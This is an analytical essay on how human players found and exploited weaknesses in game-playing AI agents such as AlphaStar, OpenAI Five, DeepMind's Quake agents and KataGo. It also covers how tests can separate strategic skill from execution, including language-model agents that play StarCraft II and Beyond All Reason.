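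A limit can weaken an agent by removing an unfair advantage or by creating a learning problem that the training method handles badly. Agents with the same delay differed greatly in strength because one could predict and the others could do so only partly or not at all. Anyone who had tested only the non-predicting agent might have concluded that it had depended on superhuman reflexes, even though a better method could recover some of the lost strength. Similarly, AlphaStar's ratings under the tightest caps may underestimate how well an agent could play with so few actions.

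Firoiu and colleagues suggested that human constraints might lead agents to more interesting strategies that people could relate to. But they measured scores and results and did not compare the agents' styles of play, so their experiments can't confirm this.

With the delay, the predicting agent learned to estimate where both characters would be a fifth of a second later, which is part of timing an attack. A good player needs this skill, but in the terms used for StarCraft it belongs to execution. The prediction network treated the opponent as part of the environment, not as a player with choices to make.

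Some proposals would replace separate caps on actions, vision and precision with one long delay. Fast, accurate clicks are worth less when they arrive half a second late, and a single number is easier to agree on than several caps. A longer delay might also favour plans that don't need split-second adjustments. But an agent could instead respond by getting better at short-range prediction. How much better would depend on the game. An agent can predict its own units' movements fairly well because it knows what orders it has given them, but an opponent can always change their mind.

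OpenAI Five's average delay of 217 milliseconds lies between the two delays that Professor Pro faced. Firoiu and colleagues describe Smash as naturally faster than Dota or StarCraft, so the same delay probably removes less of an agent's advantage in Dota than in Smash. It matters when Axe teleports into range and the agent casts Hex, but hardly matters for decisions that can wait another fifth of a second, such as grouping up or buying back a hero.

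## How humans beat the StarCraft agents

When agents play only one another, a weakness they all share can go unnoticed because none of them exploits it, but a human may find it within a few games. AlphaStar lost to people in three settings during 2019: a live exhibition in January, anonymous online games from July, and BlizzCon, Blizzard's annual convention, in November. DeepMind tightened the interface limits after the January exhibition.

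### MaNa's win over the camera prototype

On 24 January 2019, after DeepMind announced its ten wins, MaNa played the camera prototype live. DeepMind mentioned no new cap on speed, so the agent could presumably still give orders in the same fast bursts as in December.

PCGamesN reported that AlphaStar took an early lead and then made mistakes in the middle of the game. One viewer who went through the replay thought AlphaStar had a far better income and the more valuable army after both players had raided each other's bases.

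MaNa then loaded a few units into a Warp Prism, a flying transport, and dropped them at the edge of AlphaStar's base, a kind of small raid that players call harassment. The agent brought its whole army home, so MaNa picked up his units and flew out of reach. When the army left again, he came back, and AlphaStar responded the same way. MaNa had scouted the agent's Stalkers, and while they walked back and forth, he built up the Immortals that beat them. When he finally attacked, the agent was indecisive and lost.

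A human professional would probably have left a few Stalkers at home. AlphaStar could also have built a Phoenix, a fast aircraft that shoots down other aircraft and is made in the same building as the Oracle. According to the viewer, it instead queued a second Oracle, which can't attack flying units. Even when its Stalkers had the Warp Prism cornered, they didn't split up to cut it off.

Most of these solutions didn't require speed. Leaving a guard behind takes two or three commands, and ordering a Phoenix takes as many as ordering an Oracle. AlphaStar lost because it chose poorly, even though it could probably still act faster than MaNa in a fight.

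### Why the agent kept making the same mistake

Korzekwa thinks the agent lost mainly because it struggled with the camera and had trained for too short a time. He also considers a third explanation, that the agent may always have had obvious flaws and MaNa needed six games to find them.

His evidence for the camera explanation is that the agent seemed worse than the December agents at handling events on opposite sides of the map, and less willing to split its army. The December agents could see the Warp Prism and the front line at the same time, whereas the prototype had to remember whichever one it wasn't looking at. Keeping the army together makes some sense for a player who can't keep track of two groups. But the camera doesn't explain the second Oracle, because AlphaStar had already chased the Warp Prism home several times and didn't need a better view of it to order a Phoenix.

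The prototype had also trained for only seven days, half as long as the agents that beat MaNa. The agents that played TLO had trained for about as long as the prototype, and Korzekwa calculates from DeepMind's data that they lost 94% of their games against the agents that beat MaNa. The extra week of training clearly made those agents much stronger.

However, seven days of training may not always produce the same strength. DeepMind trained its camera agent against a league that already contained strong players, and estimated that it passed 7,000 MMR within the week. DeepMind's chart gives about the same rating to the agents that had beaten MaNa. If the prototype was near that rating, lack of training can't be the whole explanation.

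But the 7,000 rating came from games between agents, so it may not predict results against humans. Korzekwa points out that outsiders can't tell whether any of the agents' training opponents harassed as MaNa did. If none did, the December agents may have had the same weakness without it lowering their rating. He finds this third explanation hard to dismiss, partly because later versions of AlphaStar also failed to learn defences against such tricks. The best human players rarely have flaws that let an opponent win by getting them to repeat one obvious mistake.

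MaNa also knew more about his opponent than he had in December. DeepMind quoted him as saying that his five losses had made him realise how much his play relied on "forcing mistakes and being able to exploit human reactions". He could keep repeating the same raid against AlphaStar, whereas a human opponent would probably have left a guard at home after the second or third.

In the same announcement, DeepMind acknowledged that professionals had easily beaten earlier AI systems by provoking mistakes in inventive ways. It hoped that league training would make agents more robust. The exhibition game suggests that the prototype's seven days of training had not been enough.

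The fourth December game is a reason to combine the explanations. MaNa also had Immortals against Stalkers in that game, but AlphaStar won by attacking him from three sides at once. Korzekwa thinks seeing the whole map made such attacks easier. The preference for Stalkers was probably a weakness in both games, and the prototype could not make up for it by controlling units in several places at once.

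### Hidden games on the European ladder

In July 2019, DeepMind entered AlphaStar in Blizzard's regular online competition, the ladder. Scientific American reports that European players could opt in to a chance of playing the agent, and that DeepMind hid its identity to keep the trial blind. AlphaStar now had a camera and a stricter cap on actions. DeepMind (2019) called these limits "professionally approved conditions". Korzekwa observes that hiding the agent also gave DeepMind a practical reason to keep its speed believable, because bursts of superhuman speed would have revealed which player was AlphaStar.

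Vinyals and colleagues tested the agents at three stages of training. The agents that had only imitated humans played 30 games with each race, and those with 27 days of league training played 60. The final agents, trained for 44 days, started from the ratings the 27-day agents had reached and played another 30 games each.

| Race played by the final agent | Rating (MMR) | Games won |
|---|---|---|
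| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 of 30 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 18 of 30 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 of 30 |

All three ratings were in the range of Grandmaster, the league for the top 200 players in each region. Still, humans won 29 of the 90 games.

Korzekwa reports that accounts suspected of being AlphaStar won 90 to 95% of their early games. The accounts started without a rating, so many of their early opponents were probably much weaker than the agent. He estimated that by September the agent was beating most of the Grandmasters it met, but its rating was still too low to make it the favourite in a rematch with TLO.

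Some players worked out that they had faced an agent. Lowko, who plays in the Master League, which is restricted to the top 2% of players, noticed near the end of the game he won that his opponent was lifting its buildings into the air and flying workers into his base to fight. A human would normally have conceded instead. These moves look odd but may not be mistakes, since flying the buildings away delays defeat and workers have little other use in a lost game.

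The replays that players released contain worse mistakes. Korzekwa describes an agent that trapped itself in its own base with its buildings, much as it had walled in its new units with factories in the game described earlier. It also crowded its army into a narrow passage to reach a single enemy unit that the opponent had cleverly placed there. Only the units at the front of a narrow passage can fight properly, so a small force can destroy a larger one. The agent also kept using tactics that weren't working. Programs for the original StarCraft had the same kinds of flaw.

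After DeepMind published the final agents' replays, some viewers found more examples. One watched the longest game between AlphaStar's Terran agent and a Zerg player, and saw the agent repeatedly chase small groups of Zerglings (cheap, fast soldiers), leaving a base undefended. Another viewer praised its decisions about when to fight, and thought it could predict very accurately whether its army would win.

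An agent can easily be good at judging when to fight and bad at recognising that an opponent is repeating a trick. It decides whether to fight many times in every game, and it soon finds out whether it was right. To recognise a repeated trick, it has to connect events that are minutes apart. AlphaStar could do this in principle, because its network has a memory, which DeepMind's David Choi describes as covering the whole game so far. But an agent has little reason to learn a new response to the third identical raid if its training opponents rarely raid three times.

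### What blind games can't measure

These faults seem to have caused AlphaStar few ladder losses beyond those its rating already reflected. If weaker players could easily have beaten it with simple tricks, it would have lost to them more often than a human with the same rating. Choi's thesis includes a chart from the Nature research in which both the final agents and strong humans won about as often as Blizzard's rating model predicts at each gap in rating.

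The opponents had little chance to use what they learned, though. They didn't know they were playing AlphaStar, and if they guessed afterwards, they couldn't ask for another game. DeepMind stopped testing the 27-day agents while their ratings were still rising, because their identity had become known after 50 games. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the blind games "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play".

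The difference can be large. If H(σ) is the share of ladder opponents who use strategy σ, agent π wins a share of its blind games equal to

Σ H(σ) · P(π beats σ).

A player who has studied the agent doesn't have to choose a strategy at random. They can pick the one it handles worst, which reduces its chance of winning to

min P(π beats σ),

taken over the strategies that the player is able to carry out.

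Suppose an agent wins 85% of games against most strategies but only 10% against one kind of harassment, which 5% of opponents happen to use. Against opponents who don't know about this weakness, it wins 0.95 × 85% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 81%, of its games. A player who knows about it would use the harassment every time and win 90%. Only the 81% figure affects the agent's ladder rating.

Secrecy may also have helped AlphaStar because people who expect a human opponent use bluffs and threats that work on humans. MaNa lost several games before he realised how much he relied on them.

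### BlizzCon and the games against Serral

At BlizzCon in November 2019, visitors could play AlphaStar knowing it was their opponent. According to mxdwn Games (2019), Blizzard's president, J. Allen Brack, told the audience at the opening ceremony, "You will not win", then conceded that three of them would. The article describes the same camera and cap on actions as on the ladder.

AlphaStar also won four of five games at BlizzCon against Serral, a Zerg player and the 2018 world champion. The ratings in the Nature paper don't include these results. In his thesis, Choi describes the BlizzCon matches as an additional, unpublished evaluation that came after that research.

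The most detailed account of the five games comes from a critic who had already argued that the agents in AlphaStar's league never learned to handle a long game against Zerg. The critic was therefore looking for this weakness, but conceded that the new version was more polished than expected.

AlphaStar lost to Serral in the one game it played as Terran. It failed to wall off its bases, and it built units suited to stopping an early Zerg attack. Serral survived into the late game and produced much more powerful units, which destroyed AlphaStar's army. AlphaStar kept rebuilding the same kind of army until it lost.

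The cap may have made the lost battles harder to win, but the agent would not have needed to play faster to order different units afterwards. The loss also fits the critic's earlier argument about the league.

In the critic's account, AlphaStar's three Protoss wins owed a lot to excellent production and unit control. A Disruptor fires a slow ball of energy that the player steers towards the enemy before it explodes. AlphaStar controlled several Disruptors at once, which humans find extremely difficult in the middle of a battle. This control made up for some clear mistakes. The agent left gaps between its buildings that Zerg units could use to reach its workers, and it built the wrong units to fight Serral's army. In one game it lost its entire army and then narrowly won with a final attack.

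AlphaStar won its only game as Zerg with a well-executed early attack. The critic thought Serral had seen the attack coming and could have stopped it easily by playing more safely. Two of the four wins were very close.

Serral had to play without a warm-up or his own equipment, but the result still shows that AlphaStar could beat one of the best players in the world under its tighter limits. If the critic's description is right, though, the agent won several games through execution that the limits still permitted, and lost one because it didn't change its plan.

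A streamer at the same event, also without a warm-up or his own equipment, reportedly won seven of his ten games against AlphaStar. The person who reported this thought the streamer had largely figured the agent out by the end and would win more than 90% of the time after another hundred games. The streamer was less celebrated than the world champion but did better, as one would expect if familiarity with the agent matters more than general skill.

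The 7–3 score doesn't prove that. The streamer may have played a different mix of races, or had a style that happened to work well against AlphaStar. The order of the results would be better evidence than the total. Three losses followed by seven wins would suggest that he learned during the session, while losses spread evenly through it would suggest that he was the better player from the start.

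### Did speed hide the agent's mistakes?

Superior execution can make a strategic mistake harmless. Suppose that q is the strength of an agent's army relative to the enemy's when both sides control their units equally well, and that better control multiplies this strength by m. The agent wins the fight if

q × m > 1.

One viewer of the December games guessed that AlphaStar's control was worth 10 to 20% more army. If m is 1.2, the agent can win even with a poor mix of units (q = 0.9), because 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08. If a new limit reduces m to 1.05, the same army loses, because the product falls to 0.945. The mix of units is equally poor in both cases, but the agent appears to have a strategic weakness only under the new limit.

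MaNa's games fit this explanation well. AlphaStar's Stalkers beat his Immortals in December but lost to them later, when the agent had to control a camera. However, the matches used different agents and MaNa had also changed his approach, so the comparison can't isolate the camera's effect.

Supporters of the limits could reply that it is wrong to compare a finished agent with a newly limited one, because more training with a lower m should favour agents with a higher q. The later version did have much more training under its limits, and it played all three races well enough to reach Grandmaster. It may have made fewer strategic mistakes than the December agents, but nobody can compare the counts fairly. The agents played only ten games against professionals in December but 360 on the ladder across the three stages of training, so viewers had many more chances to find faults in the ladder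 games.

The December agents also faced an easier test, because TLO and MaNa met a different agent in each game and couldn't learn one agent's habits and exploit them in the next. The agents' 10–0 record therefore doesn't show that any of them could have withstood MaNa's harassment.

Even so, tighter limits did not solve the problem, because the agents made similar mistakes in the later games. In January, the prototype repeatedly brought its army home to face the same raid. On the ladder, AlphaStar walked into the same kind of trap more than once, and against Serral it rebuilt an army that had just lost. An agent under pressure to win by strategy should have learned to avoid these mistakes, since changing the plan would have taken only a few actions. Most likely, the limits made the mistakes more damaging against humans, but opponents in the training league rarely exploited them.

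Researchers could use TStarBot-X, a later agent from Han and colleagues (2020), to test how far practice helps people beat StarCraft agents. The paper's title, listed in the online bibliography *'AlphaStar' directory*, describes the agent as open-source. A professional could therefore play one fixed version of it for weeks, which nobody could do with AlphaStar on the ladder, while researchers tracked whether the professional's win rate rose.

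## How humans beat the Dota and shooter agents

People who played the Dota and Quake agents could often get a rematch, unlike AlphaStar's opponents on the ladder. OpenAI twice let members of the public play its Dota agents repeatedly, and DeepMind gave two professional games testers twelve hours against one pair of Quake agents. In all three cases, somebody found a way to win that worked more than once.

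### The one-on-one bot and its exploits

OpenAI's 2017 bot played one-on-one Dota 2, in which a player could win by killing the opponent's hero twice or destroying a tower. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes the bot's rate of action only as "comparable to humans". It reports that in the week of The International the bot beat professionals including the former world champion Dendi 2–0, Arteezy 10–0 and Sumail, the top one-on-one player, 6–0. Sumail called the bot unbeatable, but then won two of three games against the previous day's version.

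Pajkatt, another professional, had already beaten the bot once that Monday with an unusual purchase. A magic wand gains charges when enemies cast spells nearby, and its owner can use the charges to heal. Pajkatt bought one early, lured the bot into a fight and healed during it. OpenAI explained that the bot usually judged very well who would win a fight, but had never played anyone with an early wand.

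In training, OpenAI allowed only a few dozen sets of items, so no copy of the bot could have discovered Pajkatt's trick. The company added his items to the list. By Thursday, the bot had learned to cast spells from where its opponent couldn't see it, which stops a wand from charging. OpenAI's staff hadn't known about that rule. They don't connect this with the new items, but training against opponents who carry wands would reward casting out of sight.

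At the same event, visitors played more than 1,000 games in which they could try to beat the bot by any means they liked. Three methods worked:

- Creeps are soldiers that the computer controls and sends towards the enemy base. A player could attract the bot's creeps as they appeared and lead dozens of them around the map, until the bot's undefended tower eventually fell.
- With an Orb of Venom and a Wind Lace, a player moved much faster than the bot at the start and could get a quick first kill. They then had to use that lead to kill it again.
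- Several players rated between 6,000 and 7,000 killed the bot at the start of the game by landing three to five razes, a damaging spell, in quick succession. OpenAI notes that this takes a lot of skill.

Of these tactics, only leading the creeps away avoids a fight. The two items give the human a mechanical advantage, and winning with razes means beating the bot at aiming and timing, where one would expect it to be strongest. Unusual tactics did not always work. One player tried and failed to distract the bot with his courier, the unit that carries items to a hero.

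OpenAI wrote that fixing these problems "would be similar" to fixing Pajkatt's, which presumably meant adding them to training. It didn't report doing so, and its team had already turned to the five-player game. For that game, OpenAI expected to need a system that could handle strange situations it had never seen.

Self-play did teach the bots to counter tricks they found themselves. One new version kept losing health at the start of each game because it was baiting its training opponents into attacking. Before OpenAI realized this, it considered going back to an older version. After more self-play, the bot also learned to counter the bait, without OpenAI having to add anything to a list.

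### The losses at The International in 2018

On 5 August 2018, OpenAI Five won a best-of-three match against a team that included four people who had played professionally. According to OpenAI (2018), OpenAI Five lost only the third game, for which the audience had deliberately given it a bad set of heroes. Less than three weeks later, it lost two games at The International.

OpenAI Five lost first to paiN Gaming, in about 51 minutes, and then to a team of Chinese stars, in 45. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) estimates that the agent had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games. It also notes that the opponents were much better than in the earlier match, and that a third party now chose the heroes, whereas OpenAI Five had drafted its own in the games it won.

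The other change was to the couriers. Previously, each hero had its own courier, which enemies couldn't kill. These couriers brought a constant supply of healing items, so the agent's heroes could keep attacking when human players would have had to retreat. At The International, the whole team shared one courier that could die. OpenAI Five had trained under this rule for only six days.

OpenAI said the extra couriers had produced the agent's high-pressure style, and six days was little time to replace a style built over months of training. Still, OpenAI didn't believe that the courier change caused the losses. Three things changed at once, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

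Reporters and commentators mostly agreed on the agent's strengths and weaknesses. The Register's *Game over, machines* (2018) praised its "surgical precision" with spells and blamed the defeat on a lack of strategic planning. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players* (2018) described the agent's superhuman reactions to heroes who suddenly emerged from invisibility. The agent fell behind when it had to move around the map and take objectives. It usually kept pace with the humans on kills but rarely on gold, which often better indicates who is winning.

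The clearest failure of planning came in the second game. One of the Chinese players gathered resources to strengthen his hero while his four teammates kept the agent busy. TechYes' *OpenAI's Dota 2 defeat is still a win for artificial intelligence* reports that the bots didn't seem to notice, and that the stronger hero later helped destroy them. Mike Cook, a games researcher who followed the matches, called this a natural style for humans but "extreme long-term planning" for the bots.

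After one bot kept wasting its ultimate, a hero's most powerful ability, people inferred that bots would never think strategically. OpenAI's Greg Brockman objected to this kind of conclusion in The Outline's *Researchers want to make an AI that can destroy human beings*. He recalled a semi-professional tester who beat an early one-on-one bot every time and blamed its odd habits for its defeats. A week later the bot beat him, and he never won again, although it still had the same habits. Brockman said the system would have got rid of them if they had mattered.

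He is right that a habit can look bad and do no harm. But training removes a habit only if it loses games against the training opponents, which were copies of the agent. OpenAI's 2017 timeline also seems to describe the same tester. In it, his rating is about 1,500, higher than only 15% of players, and the bot takes about a month to beat him.

OpenAI Five may have failed against the enriched hero because it had rarely trained against opponents that used this strategy. Berner and colleagues report that early versions of the agent forced large group fights and fell far behind teams that avoided them, while later versions learned to concentrate resources in their strongest heroes. They don't date these stages, but the early one resembles the agent that lost in August. If that agent hadn't yet learned to enrich one hero, neither had the copies it trained against, so it would have had little practice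 at stopping a team that did.

If this explanation is right, more training should help without any new method for planning. TechYes reports that Andrey Kurenkov, a Stanford researcher, thought instead that the defeat called for new systems to manage long-term thinking. OpenAI Five beat OG eight months later with the same basic methods and far more training, which is evidence against his view, at least for the restricted version of Dota that the agent played.

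### The public Arena of April 2019

A few days after the OG match, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five in an event called Arena. Before the event, OpenAI said it had known its one-on-one bot would be vulnerable to clever strategies, but didn't know how vulnerable OpenAI Five would be. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, OpenAI switched off the agent's learning for the event. Every team therefore played against the same version and could repeat whatever worked.

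Between 18 and 21 April, 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games against OpenAI Five. The agent won 7,215 of these, or 99.4%, and 29 teams won the other 42. The agent's wins include 3,140 games that humans abandoned, some before play began, as Berner and colleagues explain in a footnote. Without those, it won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* combines the 4,075 wins that exclude abandoned games with the 99.4% rate that includes them.

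The first human team to win was Alpha Red, professionals from Thailand, after 459 games. ONE Esports gives the score as 34 kills to 24 after 45 minutes, which doesn't suggest that the team avoided fighting. GamesBeat reports that 115 players were on winning teams and that their average rating was 6,500, so they were very good players.

One team won ten games in a row, which leaves 32 wins for the other 28 winning teams, so at most four of them can have won more than once. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) says three other teams each won three in a row, but that would require at least 34 wins among those 28 teams. WIN.gg counts only two teams with streaks of three or more, which fits OpenAI's totals.

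ONE Esports describes how the team with ten wins played but doesn't name it. The Dota map has three lanes, along which each side's creeps march towards the enemy base. The team refused team fights and used split pushing, in which players attack along separate lanes. It also killed the agent's creeps before they could approach the team's own base. Dota's buildings are much harder to damage when attackers arrive without creeps, so the agent's heroes couldn't break through.

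The team also used invisibility to escape ambushes and to attack buildings and then retreat. It bought items that do extra damage to buildings, and once the agent's ancient was exposed, it destroyed the ancient before the agent reacted.

None of this requires players to act faster than the agent, but it does require five players who coordinate well. Invisibility alone wasn't enough, since Win.gg reports that OG lost with a line-up that included Riki, a hero known for it. The agent's reactions to heroes emerging from invisibility had impressed PC Gamer the year before, but it apparently struggled to prepare for an attack by heroes it couldn't see.

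OpenAI's scripts may be partly to blame for OpenAI Five's trouble with invisible heroes. Dota players normally deal with these heroes by buying items that reveal them, but a script decided the order in which OpenAI Five bought its items. Brockman acknowledged that the scripted parts were "a clear weakness that won't change with training", but he thought the agent could still learn to handle invisibility.

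### Why ten straight wins barely changed the total

Like AlphaStar's ladder rating, OpenAI Five's win rate in Arena could stay high despite a weakness that few opponents exploited. The ten-game winning streak against it made up 0.14% of Arena games, so even a strategy that won every time could lower the agent's win rate by only 0.14 percentage points, from 99.56% to 99.42%.

The team that won ten games in a row could probably beat OpenAI Five most times it tried, and its streak was almost certainly not luck. GamesBeat puts the win rate of teams with at least one win at 24%, and a team with that rate has less than one chance in a million of winning ten in a row. Even a team that wins three games in four would manage it only about 6% of the time.

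Few teams copied the method, even though players shared ideas on Reddit and Discord. The event lasted just over three days, people played for two and a half hours on average, and most teams weren't good enough to carry it out. Brockman told GamesBeat that nobody had found "the kinds of easy-to-execute exploits" that work on hand-programmed bots. That is consistent with one strong team having found an exploit that was hard to execute.

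The evidence that teams improved with practice is weak. Three teams had won by the 1,000th game, and another 26 got their first win in the remaining 6,257. That is a rise from 3 new winning teams per 1,000 games to about 4, which could easily be chance. The winning teams' 24% win rate is not evidence of improvement either, because it leaves out every team that practised and never won. If that rate covers all their games, the 29 teams played about 175 and lost about 133.

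OpenAI posted each result to a public leaderboard. The order of the ten-win team's results would show whether the team lost several games before it worked out what to do.

### Twelve hours against the Quake agents

DeepMind tested the effect of practice more directly. Jaderberg and colleagues wanted to know whether people could find a weakness in the Capture the Flag agents through ingenuity, adaptation and teamwork. They asked two professional games testers to play as a team against one fixed pair of agents, and the testers were allowed to talk to each other.

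The testers first played on a single, particularly complex map that the agents hadn't seen in training. After six hours, they could win consistently. They had used exploratory games to study the agents' preferred routes and drawn maps of them. Then they told each other where to go to capture flags without crossing those routes.

DeepMind then switched to a new random map for every game, as in training. Even after twelve hours of practice, the testers won only 25% of these games and drew 6.3%. Those percentages would fit four wins and one draw in 16 games. If that was the sample, the true win rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 52%.

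In DeepMind's earlier tournament, no team of two humans beat a team of two agents, so the testers did unusually well even on new maps. Practice can't explain all of the difference, though, because the tournament players weren't professional testers and couldn't talk to one another.

Comparing the two stages is more informative, because the same human testers played the same agents in both and only the maps changed. The testers went from winning regularly to mostly losing. The agents' accurate aim and quick reactions were the same in both stages, so they can't explain the difference, but the testers' chance to learn the agents' routes can. The agents had also trained on some 450,000 games on random maps, so they may have been better at finding their way around an unfamiliar one.

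The agents had no reason to vary their routes during training. The map changed every game, so no opponent could learn their usual routes on a particular map and exploit them.

### Did the winners avoid the agents' execution?

If the agents won mainly through superior execution, humans should do best when they avoid competing on it. If the agents' weaknesses came instead from gaps in training, humans should win with plays the agents had rarely practised against, whether or not those plays involved fighting.

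| Winning play | Avoided a direct contest of execution? | Had the agent practised against it? |
|---|---|---|
| Early magic wand | No, Pajkatt invited the fight | No, according to OpenAI |
| Leading creeps away | Yes | Probably not |
| Orb of Venom and Wind Lace | No, but the items favoured the human | Probably not |
| Three to five early razes | No | Unclear |
| Enriching one hero | Partly, since four team-mates kept fighting | Probably rarely |
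| Split pushing with invisibility | Mostly | Probably rarely |
| Avoiding the Quake agents' routes | Yes | No, because training maps kept changing |

The two most reliable plays against the later agents, split pushing and avoiding their routes, both kept humans out of fights. That supports critics who think the agents' main strength was execution. People who faulted OpenAI Five's planning also praised its spell casting and reactions, which supports the same view.

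But humans had a good reason to avoid fights even if the agents' advantage in them wasn't mechanical. Winning a fight also depends on choosing when to start it, whom to attack and when to leave, and OpenAI thought that even its 2017 bot was very good at judging who would win. Split pushing avoids fights, so it helps as much against an opponent with better judgement in them as against one with faster reactions. The humans' choice of tactics shows only that the agents were harder to beat in fights than elsewhere.

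The agents' lack of practice explains more of the results in the table. It can account for Pajkatt's wand, which beat the bot in a fight, as well as the plays that avoided fighting. It doesn't easily explain the early razes, which seem to have beaten the bot through skill alone, and it's hard to test where nobody recorded what the agents encountered in training. Judging by OpenAI Five's preference for group fights, the copies it trained against probably seldom spent a whole game split up and avoiding fights.

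Pajkatt's use of the wand is also the only case in which a developer added the winning play to training and described the result. The bot improved quickly and found a way to stop wands from charging. OpenAI made other changes that week and reported no rematch with Pajkatt, so this isn't a controlled test. Still, a bot that could win only through mechanics would have had trouble finding such a specific counter.

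More self-play might not have closed the gaps in OpenAI Five's training. After Arena, OpenAI trained a second agent from scratch, called Rerun, which beat the final OpenAI Five in more than 98% of games. Rerun was much stronger in the kind of game the two agents played against each other, but we can't infer from this that it could defend its ancient against five people who refused to fight.

Superior execution may also have helped create those gaps. When every training opponent controls its heroes superbly and fights in coordination, a hero who split pushes, going off alone to attack a tower, is likely to die before achieving much. Copies that tried this would have given it up before the others learned to defend against it, like the StarCraft agent that goes back to ground units.

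## Which tests separate strategy from execution

A player can win through a better plan, through better execution, or because the opponent never practised against that plan. Wins and losses alone can't show which of these happened. Two comparisons help because they reduce the role of execution. Go requires no execution beyond placing a stone, and language models that play StarCraft II through text leave most of the execution to scripts.

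### Go, where nobody can out-click anybody

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones, so fast, accurate clicking gives no advantage. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learned by self-play and is far better than any human. It normally searches through possible continuations before each move. Even without search, it plays about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players, so its strength doesn't come entirely from fast calculation.

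Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This adversary trained against frozen copies of KataGo and could query KataGo's network to predict its replies. Its training used less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, and still won 72% when KataGo used ten million search visits per move.

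The adversarial program wins by luring KataGo into losing a large ring of stones. Otherwise it plays badly and loses to amateurs. Human experts have learned the same trick and, Wang and colleagues report, can use it to beat several superhuman programs consistently without help from a computer.

Mechanical skill can't explain KataGo's earlier wins, yet KataGo loses to a plan that novices can easily learn to stop. Self-play can therefore leave gaps in strategic skill, so AlphaStar's trouble with MaNa's Warp Prism and OpenAI Five's trouble with split pushing aren't enough to show that those agents had been winning through execution. A critic could argue that a program with such a gap never understood strategy, but that wouldn't show that it won by clicking faster.

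KataGo remained vulnerable to variants of the attack after retraining. From December 2022, its developer started a small share of its self-play games from positions typical of the attack, and the retrained program stopped losing to the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained that adversary a little further. Its win rate rose from 0% to 92% with a slight variation on the original attack, and the extra training took 8% of the computing power used for the defence. Another variant won 56% of its games against KataGo's May 2024 version, even at 65,536 visits per move.

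Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. By the end, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries almost every time, as long as it could search a little. But a new adversary, trained separately with less than 5% of the computing power used to train this KataGo, won 81% of games when KataGo searched with 512 visits per move, and fewer when it searched more. Replacing the type of neural network didn't remove the weakness either, so self-play itself remains a likely cause.

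The Go results suggest testing an agent for new weaknesses after it learns to counter a known one. OpenAI's one-on-one Dota bot learned an answer to the early magic wand within days, but that doesn't prove the gap had closed. If DeepMind had retrained AlphaStar against Warp Prism raids, someone would then have needed to look for a new raid that worked against the retrained version.

### Language models that plan and leave the clicking to scripts

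In TextStarCraft II, the interface introduced by *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II*, a language model reads a summary of the game and replies with short commands. *Hierarchical Expert Prompt for Large-Language-Model* (2025) lists dozens of these commands, such as training a Stalker, building a Stargate or researching Blink. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) points out that scripts then carry out the detailed actions. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) notes that such agents typically pause the game while they decide, and the benchmark *Orak* (2025) does the same.

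When speed is not a factor, planning can beat the game's built-in opponents. In *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy*, Ahn, Kim and Choi (2025) trained several small models on professional replays, each specialising in a different kind of army, and had a larger model combine their proposals into one plan. Playing Protoss against Zerg, their agent won 82% of its games at level 7, the hardest level at which the built-in opponent doesn't cheat. As Terran it won 0 to 10%, depending on the opponent's race. Ahn and colleagues think this is because Terran needs more micro and their agent mainly handles macro. But the agent did about as badly when it played Zerg, winning 0 to 14%, and their explanation doesn't cover that. This makes the Terran results weaker evidence that a plan is worth little without the execution to support it.

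Beating Level 7 is also a weak test. Level 7 seems to be the "elite" opponent that AlphaStar could usually beat after training only to imitate humans. These agents show that planning can win without fast thinking, but not that it can win at the level of play where people disagree about AlphaStar.

The real-time strategy game Beyond All Reason offers a cleaner comparison. It has bigger armies than StarCraft and automates more routine tasks, such as choosing targets and finding paths. In *RTSGameBench* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), language models that can also read images play it through an interface that pauses the game for each decision. In full games, a minute of game time passes between decisions.

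People using the same interface as the models won all their one-on-one games at three difficulty levels. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best of the eight models tested, won 100%, 43% and 30% of its games at those levels. In four-player free-for-alls, people won at least 70% of games at every level, and no model won more than 20%. Since fast reflexes gave no advantage, better decisions probably account for most of the human lead. The test did not include GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model that other researchers have used in StarCraft.

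Even here, the agent's plans needed good execution to work. The full agent puts units into groups and gives each group a chain of conditional orders to follow until the next decision. When Kim and colleagues removed this group control, the win rate at the middle difficulty level fell from 43% to 7%, although the underlying model was the same. Anyone who saw only the weaker version could easily have blamed its planning.

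### How much the scripts do

*JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets StarCraft run in real time. A fast model, JEV, chooses a command up to once a second, while GPT-6 Astra revises the overall plan roughly once a minute and typically takes 28 seconds to answer. Playing Protoss against Zerg, the agent won all four of its games at levels 5 to 7. It lost its only game at level 8, where the opponent can see more than the rules normally allow.

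In the four wins, JEV chose to wait in 68% of its decisions. The rest were 916 commands in 53 minutes of play, or about 17 a minute, while AlphaStar's cap allows 264. This low rate doesn't mean that JEV's army moved slowly, because the scripts could turn one command into many orders. In one game, a single decision to attack sent 24 unit orders within a second.

The plan seemed to matter. Without GPT-6, JEV played 20 minutes against a level 2 opponent and never built a second base. A base costs 400 minerals, and JEV kept buying cheaper things, so its recorded savings never passed 335. GPT-6 set a second base as a goal, and the game code then held back other spending until the agent had enough minerals. Choosing that goal is strategy, but the agent stuck to it partly because of the code. Ma and colleagues also improved other parts of the agent between the two versions, and say they haven't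 isolated the effect of planning. Replacing GPT-6 with a fixed human build order could isolate it. If the agent still won as often, the model's planning would explain little of its success.

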